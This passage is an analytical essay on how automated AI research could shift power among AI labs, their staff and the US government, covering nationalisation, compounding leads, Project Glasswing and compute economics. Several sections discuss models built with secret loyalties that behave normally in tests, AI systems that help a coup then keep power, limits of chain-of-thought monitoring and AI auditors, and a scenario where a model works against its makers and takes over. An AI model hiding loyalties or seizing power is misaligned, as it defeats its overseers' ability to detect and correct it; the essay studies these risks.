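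As of early December 2026, there is no merged government project, although Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed an agreement with the White House. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation.

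The government has shown more interest in owning shares. By June it had invested directly in at least 10 companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Sam Altman then suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion, with other labs contributing the same share. Tom's Hardware reports that he did so days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and that a deal might require an act of Congress. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

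Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of a model, though the stake would not let it run the company. That interest could make officials more lenient, because the government, as a shareholder, would lose money by holding back a product.

Some people want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take half the AI companies' equity, which NOTUS describes as effectively federal control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for a takeover if investors lose faith. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other technology executives in June that "the momentum is on the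 side of people who want to nationalize" the labs.

So far, events look more like informal bargaining with executives than like Aschenbrenner's project. They are weak evidence for the effect of automation, because governments bargained with chief executives long before AI could do research. A better test would be whether a lab that no longer needs most of its staff carries out an order that its management accepts but its staff hate.

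### What else a lab loses with its staff

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for government control was that the head of a private lab with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the US government. In a footnote, he added that such a coup "wouldn't even require cooperation from AI lab employees", because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Automation therefore removes employees' ability to resist their own boss as well as the state.

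Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group no longer has to persuade anyone. Davidson discusses the paper at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

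South Korea recently showed how much that persuasion matters. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators still voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that simply obeyed would not have helped the legislators in this way.

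Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but acts on that loyalty when an opportunity comes. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the models that are best at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

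A secretly loyal model is the natural route to power for the head of a lab, because the company sells its models to ministries and armed forces and uses earlier models to help train new ones. Today dozens or hundreds of people see some part of a major release, and several see even a small change, so a chief executive who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would need accomplices. If automated researchers did the work, the chief executive might only need to give them the instruction.

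A president already has an army, but its members might refuse orders. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle. Taking over an automated lab could also give the president the best models before Congress, the courts or any rival had anything comparable. Merging all the labs would make matters worse, because employees who refused an order could no longer take their skills to a competitor.

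When a lab loses its protection, the executive branch may gain power over the legislature and the courts as well as over the company, so a gain for the state is not automatically a gain for the public. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitutional checks that have restrained American governments for centuries, and he gives the example of generals who refuse illegal orders, a check that also relies on people being able to refuse.

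Human staff are far from a perfect safeguard. Teams talk themselves into bad ideas, and Aschenbrenner himself worried that poorly vetted employees could go rogue unnoticed. But a plotter who gets rid of human staff also takes a risk, because nobody is left to check whether the AI systems are loyal. The systems might help with the coup and then keep the power for themselves. This risk would deter a careful plotter more than a reckless one.

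Employees are still using their influence. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. The signatories included chief scientists and cofounders, according to Clark's newsletter, so this was not a staff revolt against management. But it gave the public a warning from people who know the work first-hand. At a lab run by 15 people, very few could give such a warning, and they would be the people with the most to lose by speaking.

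### Whether AI could take over the checking

The same cheap AI labour that replaces researchers could also watch the people who remain. A lab that can run the equivalent of a million researchers could assign one in a hundred to auditing. That would give it 10,000 full-time auditors, far more than any lab employs now. They could read every change to a training run and look for hidden loyalties, and the lab could train them to report what they find to someone outside.

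In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws would not be enough to restrain an executive branch with superintelligent AI, because the people who enforce them could not keep up. He concludes that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their own oversight, with humans still in charge.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen doubts that oversight can keep up, because automated research will produce too much information too quickly for people to follow. Lermen also considers the proposed remedies fragile. One is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but future systems may not reason in a form that people can read. Another is to use AI auditors, which could handle the volume. But people would then have to trust the auditors, which may share the faults of the systems they inspect, particularly if the same lab trained both.

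Auditors who report to a chief executive or a president can catch misconduct by everyone except that person, even if the auditors are trustworthy. Cheap AI labour replaces the lost check only if several independent bodies have their own auditors and the right to inspect the lab. Human employees provide some of this independence without anyone's permission, since they have consciences and friends outside the company, and can call a journalist.

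The Institute for Progress, which published the recommendations by Fist and colleagues, wants Congress to require more openness about automated research, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers is most useful while many people can still see what a lab is doing. Once fewer people can, AI systems would have to do some of the refusing and reporting, and governments may not want to buy systems that refuse or report. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic gives labs that want government contracts a reason to sell models that obey.

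## The case that early automation deepens the lab's lead

A government that waits for a lab to automate its research gives the lab time to pull ahead. The lab will build the first automated researchers and use them on its own code before anyone outside can use them. If they speed up its research, it will also get their successors sooner. The state could then come to depend on the lab's models.

### How a lead compounds

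Suppose a lab trains a model that is noticeably better at AI research than its last one. The lab's staff start using it at once, while customers wait for safety tests and a release decision. The model helps staff find improvements, such as cleaner training data or a change to the network that gets more out of the same chips. They build these into the next model, which is even better at research, and the cycle repeats. By the time outsiders can buy access to the first model, the lab may already be using the second.

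Much AI research is well suited to automation. Policy analyst Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes the research as mostly a grind for small efficiency gains that add up to a lot. Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that each year, a lab with human researchers needs only about a quarter as much compute as the year before to get the same result. Anthropic has begun to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research, but forecasts of the eventual effect vary enormously.

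If automation doubles a lab's pace of research for a year, the lab makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. An outsider still working at the old pace makes one year's worth, so it falls a further year behind. More generally, the outsider's extra lag is (s − 1) × t, where s is the lab's pace as a multiple of the old pace and t is the time elapsed.

| Lab's pace relative to the old one | How much further an outsider falls behind in a year |
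|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 9 years |
| 20 times | 19 years |

The lags are in years of progress at the old pace. Ball raises the first three speeds as possibilities, though he thinks the tenfold one unlikely. The last is the top of the two-to-20-times range that Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* takes from research based on interviews with AI researchers.

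A rival that automates later can stop the gap from growing, but the gap may be large by then. Suppose a company stays exactly six months behind the leading lab. Once both work at twice the old pace, those six months contain what used to be a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, they would contain five years' worth. This is a serious problem for governments, which are slow to adopt software. The Pentagon needed more than six months just to replace Claude.

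The lead could also grow faster and faster. Better software lets a lab run more automated researchers, or better ones, on the same chips, but improvements become harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. Suppose the lab doubles the efficiency of its software in six months, and that this doubles its research labour. If each further doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the lab finishes the next one in four and a half months and the one after that in less than three and a half. If each takes two and a half times as much, the next one takes seven and a half months, and progress slows.

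Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds from past data that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which makes it more likely that automated research would accelerate progress. On that basis, fully automated research might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. But the data come from research done by people, and Forethought measures their effort by the number of researchers in the field, which is a rough guide at best. Forethought accepts that scarce compute and long training runs would slow the process, though it thinks labs could partly work around both.

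A single lasting increase in the pace of research would be enough for a lab to pull ahead, even without runaway progress, but the lab would need to keep the benefit to itself for a while. Researchers interviewed by Transformer believed that labs' best internal models were only about one release ahead of what the public could use, because investors value a company for the technical edge it can show them. Davidson, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", thinks this might change once internal models do most of the research. A lab might then gain more by keeping its best model from its rivals than by selling it.

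### How a technical lead becomes power over the state

For most purposes, such as translating documents or planning deliveries, a state can use an older model. But in cyberwarfare, defenders have to find the flaws in their software before attackers do, and a model that was excellent last year may miss flaws that this year's model finds. If a foreign power might soon have something close to the lab's best model, the state can't rely on an old one.

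The government could try to build its own model, but it would start without the lab's staff, methods or automated researchers, and it would fall further behind while it worked at the old pace. So it has to get the model from the lab. The lab can ask for something in return, such as limits on how the armed forces use the model, or help with permits and electricity. It may get these without asking, because officials have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that decides who gets a vital tool and when.

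Being ahead of the state gives a lab real leverage only if the lab is also well ahead of other labs at something the state urgently needs. The US government doesn't build its own fighter aircraft, and it copes partly because it can choose between manufacturers. Similarly, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from OpenAI and others, whose models were good enough. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic briefly seemed to have the kind of lead over other labs that would give it leverage.

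### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance.

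Criminals and hostile governments could use such a model as easily as defenders could. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic picked the members, starting with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and adding more than 40 other organisations. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

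This put the federal government in an awkward position, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk only a month earlier and other agencies were now asking whether they could use Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing terms with the company. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, already had access, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on 17 April to discuss the government's use of the model.

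Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May the White House was edging towards a reconciliation with Anthropic because the company's best models were too powerful to ignore. This is close to what the compounding-lead argument predicts. A private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and within weeks a government that had tried to shut the company out was negotiating with it.

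But Anthropic could not expand access freely. The White House objected when it proposed adding about 70 more companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, officials thought Anthropic was short of compute and feared that new users would interfere with the government's own use. Anthropic answered that compute was not a constraint. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* notes how odd the company's position had become. The NSA was using its model, the Pentagon opposed the company, and the White House was both courting it and holding it back.

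In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The government's objection had therefore delayed the expansion but not prevented it. Officials depended on the model enough to worry about their share of it, but they had also gained some influence over who else could use it.

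### The discoveries in cryptography

The state had its own lead to lose in cryptography. Codes protect data with mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly, so a government that secretly finds a quick method can read messages that everyone else thinks are safe. The NSA has employed mathematicians for decades to look for such methods. In the 1970s it knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that academics did not publish until about 1990. Much of the world's most advanced code-breaking still takes place at the agency's headquarters in Maryland, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

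In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls these substantial research advances but says they did not affect any system in use.

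The labs' private reports to the government were more alarming. In talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it.

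VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs then stopped, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had paused, in a report Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November.

*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to newer encryption, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and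 restricted access to the findings. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest standards, which rest on different mathematics.

The companies did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The citation reads like a polite objection to the NSA's approach.

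Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going further, with rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any important finding. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects such rules to fail because foreign companies could do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

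Automation can weaken the state's position as well as the lab's, because it gives private companies a substitute for the NSA's scarce mathematicians. The same could happen in other fields where governments rely on experts whom few outsiders can match, such as weapons design.

It is hard to tell how much the NSA has lost. It may have known about these weaknesses for years, in which case it lost a secret but not its lead. Its mathematicians are still useful for checking what AI finds. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that if an attack breaks a code in a few hours, anyone can verify it by running it. A claim to have made a long attack somewhat faster is much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that the theorem means what it should. With the labs' models and decades of secret research to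 build on, NSA mathematicians might well outdo the labs, but they would still need the models.

The labs reported their discoveries rather than trying to use them against the state, and they apparently stopped work when the NSA asked. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct research into code-breaking and who sees the results. So a lab may hand over knowledge that the state badly wants, either because its leaders agree with the government or because they fear what it would do if they refused.

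### What happens between lab and government in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is the best-known account of how the relationship between AI companies and the state might develop. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. One of the scenario's main premises, as Transformer notes, is that the public may never see the most powerful models.

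Early in the story's 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model called Agent-2. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because hardly anyone else could stop it by then. The officials care most about the model's hacking skills. Somebody suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers from the technology industry argue that this would destroy what makes the company valuable, and the president settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. At this point the lab's lead protects it, much as the scarcity of its researchers does in jhallard's argument.

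Chinese spies then steal Agent-2. The White House tightens its hold on OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. Research keeps accelerating, and by September the lab makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. In October a whistleblower reveals that its newest model may be working against its makers. The government sets up a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials to oversee the company, but still doesn't seize it.

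The story has two endings. In one, the committee presses on because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually takes power from both the company and the government. In the other, the committee slows down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the rival American companies' compute to OpenBrain, and the small group on the committee gains extraordinary power.

In both endings, the lab's lead puts its executives on the committee, and they end up governing alongside officials rather than simply defeating the state. It may matter little to everyone else which members came from the lab and which from the government. The scenario is fiction, and it makes such a merger more likely by giving OpenBrain a clear lead over its American rivals. In reality, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed much closer together, so Washington has not had to rely on any one of them.

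### Why the lead might not last

When several labs automate their research at about the same time, none gains much on the others. The cryptography episode suggests this is happening, since researchers at two labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other and a third was making progress. Anthropic's advantage in hacking also seems to have been short-lived. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the company argued in June that a technique for bypassing the safeguards on its new Fable 5 model would draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a motive to say so, because it was trying to show that the government had treated it unfairly. But if it was right, at least some of the abilities that had made Mythos special in April were on sale to the public two months later.

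Competition between labs helps a state that wants to choose its supplier, but it helps less if all the labs extend their lead over the state. The government could still replace any one company, but it would depend on the industry as a whole, and the companies might agree on terms that none could insist on alone. Google and OpenAI employees had called for this kind of common front in their open letter, but the companies did not form one.

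An agency or smaller company can also speed up its own research by using the leading lab's latest public model. If the lab works at twice the old pace and the outsider at one and a half times, the outsider falls six months further behind in a year, instead of the twelve it would at the old pace. A lab that kept its models to itself would give up a great deal of the revenue it needs to pay for compute and satisfy investors. It might still accept that loss if it expected secrecy to give it a decisive lead.

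Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $6,000 in two. An ability that only one lab's richest customers can afford soon becomes cheap enough for almost any government department.

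Falling prices help a state that wants AI to do a fixed job, such as sorting visa applications or checking old software for known kinds of flaw. They help less where the state has to beat an opponent, because the opponent gets the cheaper models too. The leading lab also benefits, since it can run more automated researchers for the same money. The estimate covers the price of using a model at a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't show that a newcomer could train the next frontier model cheaply.

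### How a visible lead can provoke the state

The compounding argument assumes that the government lets the lead grow, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Kahn reports that Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching off both models for everyone.

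Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept users from Fable 5's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Some critics blamed Anthropic for advertising its models as dangerous. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," said the security researcher Peter Girnus. Others thought the administration was punishing the company again.

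The department lifted the controls 18 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI did so, though Altman complained about the process. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly.

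In these cases the state got its way without owning a lab, hiring a researcher or building a model. Its powers over exports and sales let it keep a lab's best product from customers, which hurts the lab even if the state can't make anything as good. The order on foreign nationals also threatened the research. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order could send Chinese-born researchers home. As researchers come to rely on internal models for most of their work, a government could stop that work by cutting off their access to the models, even if no one resigned.

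But stopping a lab is easier than getting a better model out of it. Each restriction also slows American companies while foreign ones continue, and it may keep the model from organisations that need it for defence. The government dropped its strictest controls on Fable 5 within three weeks, which suggests that it also saw drawbacks in them. European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch". Foreign governments are in the weakest position because they depend on both the lab's decisions and Washington's.

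A lab that expected this reaction might try to keep its lead secret until it was too large for the state to undo. That would be difficult for a company that has to impress investors and win customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also so far warned officials about their most dangerous discoveries. A secret lead would also need an enormous amount of compute, and data centres are much harder to hide than a model.

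## The case that power passes to whoever owns the computers

A lab can copy an automated researcher as often as it likes, but every copy needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If several labs have automated researchers of about the same quality, skilled staff no longer give any of them an advantage, and the lab with the most compute makes the fastest progress. Power would then move from the people who know how to build models to whoever controls the computers. That might be the lab, the company that rents it chips, or a government that can seize the data center or cut off its electricity.

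How much power moves depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

### What cheap labour is worth without more chips

Economists describe this trade-off with the kind of formula that gave the cost of a walkout, now with compute as one of the inputs:

R = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

R is research output, here the pace at which AI software improves. C is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour of any kind, and a is the weight on compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, now between compute and labour, equals 1/(1 − r). If C and L both start at 1, R also starts at 1.

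Suppose that a is 0.5 and that automation multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so output rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98 times its starting level. More labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so output can never more than double.

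| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | The most that labour alone could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

For a lab that already has 100 times the labour, the formula implies that doubling the labour again would raise output by only half of one per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, while doubling the compute would raise it by 98 per cent. Such a lab would accept almost any terms to get more chips. At an elasticity of 2.58, doubling the labour would instead raise output by 94 per cent, and doubling the compute for experiments would raise it by only 5 per cent.

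But automated labour itself runs on compute. A lab that doubles its stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments, which doubles its research output however easily labour can replace experiments. So chips stay valuable either way. Labs are already moving compute towards automated labour. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

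The elasticity matters most for a lab that has better software than its rivals but fewer chips. The lab can stay ahead only if its automated researchers can make up for the experiments it lacks the chips to run. Otherwise its progress soon stalls, and a rival with more chips catches up.

### Estimates from what labs have bought

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one lab in one year. They assumed that labs try to do their research as cheaply as possible, so a lab buys more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per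 cent relative to the price of compute. It is high if compute can do the work of people, and close to zero if each is useless without the other.

Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then reasoned that as models grow, researchers need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, meaning runs about as large as the ones that train its main models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

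Both results come from the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than wages. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, which was falling fast, then labs were using compute in place of researchers. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If that is the relevant price, labs spent a growing share on compute even as it got more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it. Which result to believe therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

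The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most labs, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Their headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and much of their wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The estimate of 2.58 uses somewhat better data. But allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right thing to measure.

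In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could get better evidence by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves the compute needed for experiments to future research.

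### Whether small experiments are enough

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, people arguing about how easily labour could replace computing power in AI research had to use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could speed it up only about sixfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that factories are a poor guide to whether compute will hold back AI research. Studies of factories usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply AI research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And an AI lab can test its ideas at small scale, which a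 washing-machine factory can't do.

Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for automated researchers. If a lab halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Forethought also points out that algorithms have kept improving even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. This is its response to sceptics who might argue that only near-frontier experiments count and that these keep growing.

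This is a good argument, though progress may have continued because the largest training runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have so far helped mostly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only a lab with enough compute to use it, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips would stop improving however good its ideas were. A more optimistic reading they offer is that researchers found large-scale improvements because they were looking for them. A lab that expected no more chips would look for different kinds of improvements.

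Forethought's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean compute holds research back only after a great deal of progress. But in the formula, the two ends of that range give different results fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, output rises 32-fold if r is 0 and about 10-fold if r is −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are 316-fold and 20-fold. Forethought calls its work a rough research note. Its guess rests partly on a judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, which is close to what the sceptics dispute.

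AI researchers expect a bottleneck to slow progress but not stop it. The two-to-20-times range that Transformer quoted comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies replacing each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a queue. They also thought better-designed experiments with fewer bugs would get much more out of the same chips. Small tests have limits because some techniques work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

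With a set to 0.5 in the formula, a two-to-20-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity between 0.5 and about 0.93. Even the most optimistic answer is below 1, which means that compute eventually limits how much adding labour can help. But these were guesses that five people made in March 2024, before any lab had agents that could do much of the work.

A thought experiment suggests that automating research could help a lab achieve much more, even with no more chips. It starts with an ordinary lab that has 4,000 researchers, 10 million chips and a year to work. A slow lab has 800 researchers of middling talent and only one week, but it has 500 million chips, so its total compute is about the same. It would surely achieve much less, because its staff would have no time to think about one result before choosing the next experiment. An automated lab has the ordinary lab's chips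 and 200,000 first-rate researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. If too little thinking time would hold the slow lab back so much, the extra thinking time should help the automated lab a great deal. Anyone who expects the slow lab to achieve a tenth as much as the ordinary lab has some reason to expect the automated lab to achieve perhaps ten times as much.

The comparison is useful because people who expect little from automation then have to explain why today's labs happen to have about as much thinking time as they can use. They could answer that labs have spent years fitting their methods to the number of people and chips they have, so a sudden increase or decrease would work badly at first. And if ideas need to be tested near full scale, more thinking can't replace those tests.

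### Limits on working in parallel

Some delays would remain even if a lab had plenty of both chips and researchers. The economist Phil Trammell describes them for Epoch AI in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from the fact that a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first, whereas a second factory doubles robot production. A million automated researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find.

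Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more of these sequences at once, but any one sequence finishes sooner only if the chips themselves get faster. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Tools can raise these limits. Anthropic's agent teams, for instance, coordinate many AI agents on one project. Automation could still set off runaway progress if such tools improve as fast as research labour grows. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration takes longer, or research settles at a faster but steady pace. Nobody knows which is more likely. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when adding more stops helping.

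This weakens the case that power passes to whoever owns the computers, as well as the case for a runaway lead. A rival with ten times the chips can explore more possibilities at once, but it can't simply make up the months that an early leader has already spent on experiments that had to happen in order.

For now, labs seem to need more chips every year to keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, even when they accept Anthropic engineers' generous estimate of how much Claude helps them. They expect the gain to grow, so labs could become less dependent on new chips.

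### Why big spenders on compute stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why falling training costs need not help small competitors catch up with those who have a lot of compute. The cost of training a system to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Such improvements let more people afford any given ability (the access effect), but they also let everyone get more from the money they were already spending (the performance effect).

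If training becomes ten times as efficient, a university with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $10 million. A lab with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion, so it still has a thousand times as much to work with. The lab also reaches each new ability first, and for a while it may be the only one to have it.

The advantage of having more compute shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and no one gains much by spending more on that now. The advantage matters most in contests such as financial trading, where being slightly better than an opponent can win everything. Cyberwarfare is another such contest, so a state has a reason to want access to the largest stock of compute.

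Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone gets each improvement at once. But the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and kept some discoveries secret, so their lead may be larger than in the model. Selling access to their AI models narrows that lead. The argument applies to whoever pays for compute, whether they own it or rent it. OpenAI, for example, has the advantages of a big spender although it owns almost none of its chips.

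### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share came to about 5 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of low-precision arithmetic, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

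| Lab | Compute it used at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
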